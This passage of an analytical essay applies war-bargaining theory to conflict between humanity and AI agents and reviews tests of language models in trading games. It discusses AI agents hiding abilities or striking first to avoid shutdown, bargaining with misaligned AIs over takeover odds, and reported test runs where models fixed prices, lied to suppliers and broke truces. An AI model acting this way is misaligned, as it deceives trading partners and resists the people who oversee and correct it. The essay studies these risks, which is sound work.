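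A large advantage from striking first creates the same problem. If whoever attacks first wins 70 per cent of the time, each side in the example above expects 60 from a surprise attack, and they can't both have 60 out of 100. Fearon doubted that such an advantage had caused wars by itself, since leaders did not reason this way even in July 1914. He thought smaller advantages made agreement harder by reducing the range of divisions both sides would accept.

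*War Is in the Error Term* argues that these conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that chance partly determines whether a particular dispute ends in fighting.

### War before the balance shifts

Commitment is hardest when one side is growing stronger. Suppose A and B must divide a prize worth 1 now and another worth 1 later. If they fight now, the winner takes both prizes, and A has an 80 per cent chance of winning. If they wait, A's chance falls to 20 per cent. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 in each remaining period. Fighting now is therefore worth 2 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4 to A and 0.2 to B.

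Both would prefer a deal in which A took 0.75 of each prize, which would give A 1.5 and B 0.5. But by the second period B could expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from fighting, so it would no longer settle for 0.25 and would leave A at most 0.3. Even if B gave up the whole first prize, A could count on no more than 1.3 in total, so A attacks.

A does this even if it judges B's strength correctly, does not think B unusually greedy and does not expect an attack. Fearon emphasises that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. German leaders in 1914 feared that a stronger Russia would pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised restraint, but the promise would have been pointless because it was obviously unenforceable. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany more willing to risk war but was not the war's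 only cause.

Powell derived the general rule that bargaining breaks down when the rising side's expected gain from fighting grows by more in one period than war would waste. In the example, B's gain from fighting rises from 0.2 to 0.7, an increase of 0.5, while war would waste only 0.4.

The speed of the shift therefore matters as well as its size. The table extends the example to four periods, with a prize of 1 in each. In every row, A's chance of winning falls from 80 to 20 per cent.

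| A's chance of winning in each period | What A expects from fighting at once | Most that B can credibly promise A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 2.8 | 1.9 | A attacks |
| 80%, 50%, 20%, 20% | 2.8 | 2.6 | A attacks |
| 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% | 2.8 | 3.0 | Peace is possible |

In the last row, B can give A the first two prizes, 0.7 of the third and 0.3 of the fourth, and neither side could do better by fighting at any point.

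### Humanity as the declining side

In a conflict with AI agents, humanity would probably be the side losing its advantage. It is stronger now, and a government that expected to become weaker than the AI agents would have reason to act before that happened. Salib and Goldstein call this a Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta.

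In a first strike, humans might only shut the agents down or retrain them, and people might be better off if it worked. But an agent that expected this would have reason to hide its abilities or attack first. According to the LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, there is also a significant risk that states will go to war with one another before one of them develops superintelligence.

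In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) argues that private information and commitment would be worse problems between humans and AI than between states. AI abilities are hard to measure, and nobody can reliably predict a system's behavior from its inner workings. A war between humans and machines would have no precedent, and the two sides might draw different conclusions from the same facts. AI systems also gain power as developers add data and computing. Some abilities may appear suddenly, and AI systems may speed up their own improvement. These sudden gains would be closer to the top row of the table than the bottom one.

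Goldstein adds that humans and an AI would lack focal points, meaning obvious limits that each side expects the other to respect. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities or prisoners. An AI may have no cities, civilians or territory for humans to spare in return, so the two sides might not find a limit to agree on even if both wanted a limited war.

A concession can also shift the balance of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands from Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they thought he would use the islands to press for more, and Fearon thinks this may have contributed to a war that both countries wanted to avoid. A dispute over an AI's off-switch would be similar. An AI that accepted the switch would be at humans' mercy in every later negotiation, while humans who gave it up would lose their main means of enforcing a deal.

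One reader of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* objected that neither humans nor AIs are likely to act as a single party. Goldstein replied that one AI, or several acting together, would need only enough power to compete with states. That answers the objection for AIs, but a divided humanity would find it harder both to strike first and to keep its promises.

### Barnett's doubts

Barnett sees no good reason to think any of the three conditions will apply between humans and AI. He is probably right about indivisible goods, since energy, land, money and most computing power can be shared. He may be partly right about information, because a very capable AI would understand human strength well and could demonstrate its own. But some demonstrations would do serious harm, and others would show humans which weakness to repair.

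His view is least convincing on commitment, because an AI that kept improving would have less and less to lose by breaking an agreement. He himself estimates around a 5 per cent chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction, if transformative AI arrives this century.

One of his critics accepted that a settlement was likely but doubted that people would like it, since humans could demand no more resources than the AI would use up getting rid of them. A tiny share of an enormous future economy might eventually make everyone rich, but if people kept 0.01 per cent of the world's land in the meantime, each would have less than two square metres. The critic added that an AI that wanted to expand would value resources most at the beginning, when giving them up would hurt people most.

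A continuing shift in power makes the settlement worse. In the two-period example, A can still hope for 0.3 of the second prize. If A's later chance of winning were 1 per cent instead of 20, B would never have to leave A more than 0.11.

### A promise not to switch AIs off

Salib and Goldstein argue that humans could not credibly reassure AI agents with a bare promise not to shut them down. Keeping the promise would leave a misaligned AI with computing power that humans could otherwise use for their own goals, and a more generous promise would leave it with more. Humans could also repeal any law that contained the promise, and they would have a growing reason to do so if they expected AI agents to become dangerous. An agent that understood this would expect an attack and might prefer to strike first.

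Salib and Goldstein believe that rights to trade avoid the trap because both sides gain from every exchange. The two-period example partly supports them. If peaceful trade brought A an extra 0.05 a period, peace would be worth 1.4 to A, as much as fighting. But if A's later chance of winning were 5 per cent, B could promise A only 1.15, and trade would have to bring A 0.125 a period to make up the difference. So trade can offset a modest shift in power, but a larger shift requires more valuable trade, and AI agents may need humans less as they improve.

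### Smaller steps and slower growth

Small repeated exchanges, such as Salib and Goldstein's trade of computing time for a vaccine, limit what either side can lose through a single betrayal. But computing power can make an AI stronger, as the islands might have strengthened Stalin. Fearon found that concessions that strengthen the recipient lead to war only if even the smallest possible concession abruptly changes the military odds. Gradual exchange can therefore continue through a slow shift in power, but it breaks down if there is a sudden jump in ability or once the AI can take the rest.

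Goldstein would cap improvements in AI capabilities to limit the shift in power. In the two-period example, peace becomes possible if A's later chance of winning stays at 30 per cent or more. The rising side may also benefit from a cap, because it avoids being attacked while it is weak. For much the same reason, European powers that had gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some as well. A cap is the only remedy here that removes the cause of the problem, but it is an agreement that someone has to enforce, and one developer or country that ignored it could start the shift again.

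Goldstein also recommends measuring AI abilities more carefully. Better measurement should prevent some wars that would begin in error, but it can't make a promise credible. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight Hitler as it grew more certain of what he wanted. Better tests might similarly make humans more willing to fight by convincing them that they were about to lose their advantage.

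He also proposes letting AI systems take part in democratic institutions, either as citizens of existing countries or in a state of their own. Voting would give them a peaceful way to achieve some of their goals. But Olson argues that England's constitution lasted after 1688 because no faction could defeat all the others. An AI faction that became strong enough to defeat the others would no longer need to accept the result of a vote.

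### Guarantors and security

The gunslingers could make peace if there were a sheriff. In the two-period example, a third party would only have to impose a penalty of 0.1 on B for fighting in the second period, since B could then credibly promise A the missing 0.1. But the third party would have to be able to do this after B had grown stronger, and human courts probably couldn't. Another AI might keep pace with B, but humans would then depend on that AI, and it might do better by joining B.

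AI agents may find it easier to make promises to one another. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes agents that constrain their own future actions and let others verify the constraints, for example through a server that both trust. A constraint that an agent could never remove would still bind it after any shift in power. But humans would need to be able to check that the constraint was genuine, and developers cannot yet prove this for the large models they build.

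Assets held as security work like a guarantor's penalty. If B would forfeit something worth 0.1 by fighting, A no longer has reason to attack. If A's later chance of winning were 5 per cent, the security would have to be worth 0.25. It would therefore have to grow with B's strength, and B must never be able to seize it. The system Salib and Goldstein suggested, which would cripple chip production, wouldn't require anyone to hold assets. But an AI could disable it, or build factories that the system didn't reach. Barnett's critic doubted that even all the world's nuclear weapons could do enough damage to deter AI systems that had spread widely.

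### Deals with misaligned AIs

Some proposals call for bargaining with an AI before it is strong enough to win. *Agenda*, an online plan for trading with partly misaligned AIs, describes an AI with a 20 per cent chance of taking over the world. At present, its best option may be to attempt a takeover, because developers would probably delete it if it revealed itself. Under the plan, it could reveal itself and accept 20 per cent of what is at stake instead. If the developers then showed that its real chance was only 5 per cent, its share would fall accordingly.

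Such a negotiation could leak secrets that either side might use against the other. *Agenda* therefore suggests that each side appoint an AI delegate that it trusts. The two delegates would negotiate in a sealed system, announce the result and have their memories erased. Developers would also promise never to use fake negotiations as a trap, and keep that promise long enough to earn a reputation for it. Separate organisations could hold an AI's payment in trust and represent its interests. *Agenda* acknowledges that reputation won't prevent a broken promise when breaking it is worth more than the reputation, and that no single company can commit civilisation's resources.

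These divisions reflect the AI's chances on the day of the deal. An AI that expected an 80 per cent chance next year would either wait or accept 20 per cent now and demand more later. A deal is safer for humans if the AI does its part while it is weak, for example by revealing its misalignment or pointing out a flaw in its developer's security. It couldn't take that information back after growing stronger. The AI would then have to trust humans to pay. A trust fund outside the developer's control would help.

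Even if AI systems as a whole are gaining power, a model that expects its company to replace it is a declining power like A. It may therefore welcome a deal that gives it more than it could expect from a revolt. Good security makes a revolt less attractive, so the company can offer less in the deal.

*Agenda* also considers an AI with a 99.9 per cent chance of defeating humans, which might offer them 0.1 per cent of the reachable universe to avoid the small risk of losing. Humans would do well to accept, since they would otherwise almost certainly lose. But if the AI's remaining risk later disappeared, it would no longer have that reason to leave them their share.

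## Reputation among agents that can be copied

When nobody can enforce a promise, an AI agent might still keep it to protect its reputation, as the Maghribi traders did. But a Maghribi trader had only one body and one name, which he needed for the rest of his working life. An AI agent can run as a thousand copies or start again under a new name, and its developer can retrain it to pursue different goals.

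### Names that cost nothing

People on the internet could escape a bad reputation long before AI agents could. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) mentions a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. When the members found out, she took her stories to other groups, and by the last report she was claiming to be dying of AIDS.

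In their model, members of a large population meet in random pairs each period to play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get nothing, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 2 while the cooperator loses 1. A share α of the players leaves every period and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up the full history of every name. If nobody can change names, players can punish whoever cheated last time, and almost everyone cooperates. If new names are free, a player can cheat, collect 2 and return next period under a new name, looking like any other newcomer.

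Players can still protect themselves if veterans sometimes defect against newcomers, who have to accept this until they have a record of their own. Cheating then gains a veteran 1 now, but he is treated as a newcomer again afterward. Friedman and Resnick worked out how often veterans must defect to make a fresh name unattractive. They also proved that if players occasionally make mistakes, no other arrangement does much better. The best average payoff is 1 − α/(2 − α), compared with 1 when names are permanent.

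| Players replaced each period | How often veterans must cheat the newcomers they meet | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51% | 0.995 |
| 10% | 58% | 0.947 |
| 20% | 69% | 0.889 |

The loss is small, but it falls entirely on newcomers, most of whom have done nothing wrong. It would be larger among AI agents if they came and went faster than people do.

Copying causes a worse problem because it breaks the model's assumption that each player uses only one name at a time. Suppose it costs 5 in dues to establish a trusted name, and the owner can then cheat once for 20. An agent that does this with a thousand names makes 15,000. Where traders can choose their partners, the copies could also build good records by trading with one another, without paying any dues to strangers.

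A fee for each new name would discourage this, but Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee high enough to deter rich players may keep poor ones out. In a market shared with AI agents, humans might be the poor players who are kept out.

"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" favours a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary gives each person only one for each marketplace, using encryption so that even the intermediary can't tell which identifier belongs to whom. Anyone who trades without one looks untrustworthy. The intermediary must be able to recognise someone who applies twice, which it can do by checking passports if the applicants are people. For AI agents, it would first have to decide whether an applicant is a single running copy, a model or the company that owns it. Identifiers for copies would be nearly as easy to replace as free names, since each new copy could get its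 own. Identifiers for companies would work better, since a company can pay damages and wants to stay in business, but they would do little to restrain an agent that had escaped its company's control.

### One record for many copies

Traders could instead hold every copy of a model responsible for what any copy did, as the count of Champagne threatened all of Piacenza's merchants over a few robbers. This could make copies more trustworthy than people.

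In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a cheat gains 2 at once and loses 2 in every later round, so a lone trader stays honest if its discount factor is at least 0.5. Now suppose N copies share both a goal and a record. If one of them cheats, the group still gains only 2, but it loses 2N in every later round. Honesty then pays when

δ ≥ 1 / (N + 1)

With 1,000 copies, the threshold is about 0.001, so even a group that cared very little about the future would not let one member cheat.

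But if all the copies cheat in the same round, they gain 2N in that round and lose 2N in each later one, so the threshold returns to 0.5. A shared record therefore discourages isolated cheating much more than coordinated cheating. Copies with the same goal and the same information might arrive at the same plan without discussing it.

A shared record can also fail when copies work for different people and care only about their own results. Suppose each of 1,000 copies has a 1 in 1,000 chance per round of making a mistake that looks like cheating. The shared record then has a 37 per cent chance of surviving each round. For a copy that would otherwise have a discount factor of 0.9, the effective figure drops to about 0.33, so it has little reason not to cheat before another copy damages the record. Partners could forgive occasional mistakes, but then they could also end up forgiving deliberate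 cheating.

### How long an agent expects to last

An AI agent has no natural lifespan, so it might value a good name for longer than any merchant could. But it might also expect its company to replace it within months. A short life matters less if deals are frequent. Suppose an agent has about a 4 per cent chance of being replaced each week, so that it lasts six months on average. If it trades weekly, its discount factor can be as high as 0.96. If it makes one deal every six months, it has only a 36 per cent chance of still being there for the next one, and it does better to cheat.

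Replacement is more dangerous when the agent knows the date in advance, because the agent can cheat in its last deal without losing later ones. Friedman and Resnick avoid the problem by assuming that players never know when they will leave. They also mention a model by the economist Steven Tadelis in which traders can sell their names when they retire, which gives them a reason to keep the names valuable to the end.

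A company that sells AI services has a similar reason to protect its brand. Its AI agent has that reason only if it cares about the company's income, or if its successor will use the reputation for goals the agent shares. If the company changes those goals in retraining, the successor still inherits the reputation, but the old agent gains nothing from having protected it.

### Agents that can read each other's code

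People rely on reputation partly because they can't see what a partner intends to do, but programs might be able to. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a game in which each player submits a program to play for him, and each program can read the other's text before it chooses. Both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise.

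With the earlier payoffs, both get 3. A player who submits anything else meets a program that defects, so he gets at most 1 and neither player gains by switching. They cooperate even if they meet only once and nobody else hears about it. Tennenholtz also proved that programs can sustain almost any outcome that gives each player at least what he could secure against hostile opponents. As with the folk theorem for repeated games, this includes very unequal outcomes.

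His program is fragile, because one extra space in the text would make two programs written to cooperate defect. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that simulates the other one and does whatever it would do. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so each has a small chance of cooperating without simulating the other. If that chance is 1 per cent, a program that always defects gets 5 once in a hundred games and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.04, which is still much worse than a cooperator gets. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, study this kind of program further and note that it responds in the same way to any two programs that behave the same, however they are written.

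Real AI agents are harder to inspect than these programs. A language model's behavior depends on its instructions and memory as well as the billions of numbers it learned in training, so comparing model files would not reveal that one copy had been told to cheat. Each agent would also need proof that the program it was shown was the one actually running. To be fully simulated, an agent would have to hand over a working copy of itself, which few companies would allow.

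Copies of one model, run by one owner, could overcome these obstacles most easily. Humans could hardly take part, because a person has no code to submit and can't yet verify a large model's code. People instead use legal contracts, which *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes as conditional commitments in which each side binds itself to perform if the other does. Contracts require a court, which AI agents that could verify each other's code might not need. A person could send a program to negotiate for him, but the other agents would be trusting a program that he might still be able to overrule.

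Commitments that help the parties can also hurt everyone else. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of sellers that promise to match any competitor's price. None can then win customers by charging less, so all can charge what a monopolist would. AI sellers able to read each other's pricing code could do the same.

### Language models in repeated games

No one has yet tested these ideas on agents that can fully read each other, but researchers have had language models play many repeated games. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) tested three OpenAI models that are now obsolete, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, against one another and against simple human-like strategies. The models generally did well in games that rewarded self-interest, such as the prisoner's dilemma, but badly in games where they had to coordinate. If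 a partner defected even once, GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in prisoner's dilemma tournaments against classic strategies such as tit for tat. In these evolutionary tournaments, strategies that scored well became more common in the next stage. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even among hostile players and scored very badly as a result.

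The models also wrote nearly 32,000 explanations of their moves. Many discussed how long the match was likely to last and what the opponent would do next, and Payne and Alloui-Cros found that this reasoning affected the moves. So at least some models respond to the incentives that reputation relies on. The OpenAI result is less reassuring, because a habit of cooperating that doesn't depend on incentives may not last if companies keep whichever agents earn the most.

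*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared models from several providers and generations and found that they had become alike in competitive games but still differed in how much they cooperated. A trader who had learned to deal with one company's agents could therefore badly misjudge another's.

Reputation also works only if customers reward good sellers. Microsoft researchers built *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which customers' AI agents negotiate with and buy from agents representing businesses. All the models tested had a strong bias towards the first offer they received, so answering quickly helped a business 10 to 30 times as much as offering better quality. Such buyers would give a seller little reason to build up a good record, though developers could seemingly fix this bias.

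### A year of selling drinks

The most detailed record of AI agents in business comes from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year and tries to make as much money as possible. The model starts with $500 and has to find suppliers, set prices and answer complaints. In a competitive version called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can write to each other.

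Futurism reported in February 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel to fix prices in the Arena. Andon Labs described later models in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The counts out of 12 come from Andon Labs' other business simulations, so they can't be compared exactly with the Arena results.

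| Model | Price-fixing | Lies to suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Cartels in 4 of 12 runs | Few or none |
| Claude Fable 5 | Cartels in 9 of 12 runs | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | Proposed or joined cartels in all 6 Arena games | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | None, after rejecting the idea about 30 times | Yes |
| GPT-6 Sol | None | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | None | Yes |

A company's name is a poor guide to how its next model will behave. The first four rows are all Anthropic models released within a few months of each other, but someone who judged Fable 5 by Opus 4.8's record would have trusted it too much. Judging Opus 5.5 by Opus 5's record would have led them to expect cartels, which it didn't form. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-6 Astra never lied, but GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers.

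Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier refused to give it a discount. Opus 5.5 then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. Human buyers also bluff like this. The lie worked because the competitor had no way to check it, and reputation is worst at preventing cheating that can't be checked. But lying was not necessary for success, since the honest GPT-6 Astra earned the most of any model, ending with $15,515 on average, against $9,235 for Opus 5.5.

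The models also cheated each other. When Opus 5 played against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed similar arrangements.

Inc. Russia describes how one truce failed. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks, which cost $1.50 a bottle, for less than $2.15. Once the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day Opus 5 also cut its price to $2.14. GPT-5.6 Sol then demanded that the simulated management fine or disqualify Opus 5 for breaking the agreement.

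The truce was weak because a seller who broke it gained far more on the first day than it lost on each later day. Suppose customers buy 300 bottles a day from whoever is cheapest, and the three sellers share them equally if their prices are the same. At $2.15, each seller earns $65 a day. A seller who drops to $2.14 earns $192 on the first day. If the others only match the new price, each seller then earns $64 a day, so the cheat has gained $127 and loses just $1 a day afterwards. If the others had instead cut their prices to $1.50, the cost of a bottle, the cheat would have lost the whole gain within two days, but they would have earned nothing either. The broken promise was good for customers in this case, but the example suggests that agents that are quick to retaliate may not retaliate hard enough to make promises worth keeping.

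The Arena gives reputation little chance to deter cheating. The models knew they were dealing with other AIs, but each used a human pseudonym, so a model that cheated did not carry a bad reputation into the next game. Management accepted complaints but never acted on them. The same models might keep more of their promises if they had permanent names, or if a court fined them for cheating.

The models may also behave differently when the money is real. Andon Labs acknowledged that they recognized the test as a simulation, and that it gives scattered observations, not a firm comparison of how trustworthy models are. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson still thinks the results deserve attention, because people can usually tell a game from real life and nobody has shown that current models can. The break-in at Hugging Face had a real victim, which is another reason not to assume that models behave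 better outside a game.

Even a perfect score in these tests would reveal little about how a model would act if it could take over. Models learn to bargain from human writing and from what their developers reward in training, and the tests measure those habits with only a few thousand dollars of pretend money at stake. No player in the Arena can seize its rivals' machines, let alone everything its customers own, so the results can't show what a model would do if the prize were worth more to it than its reputation.
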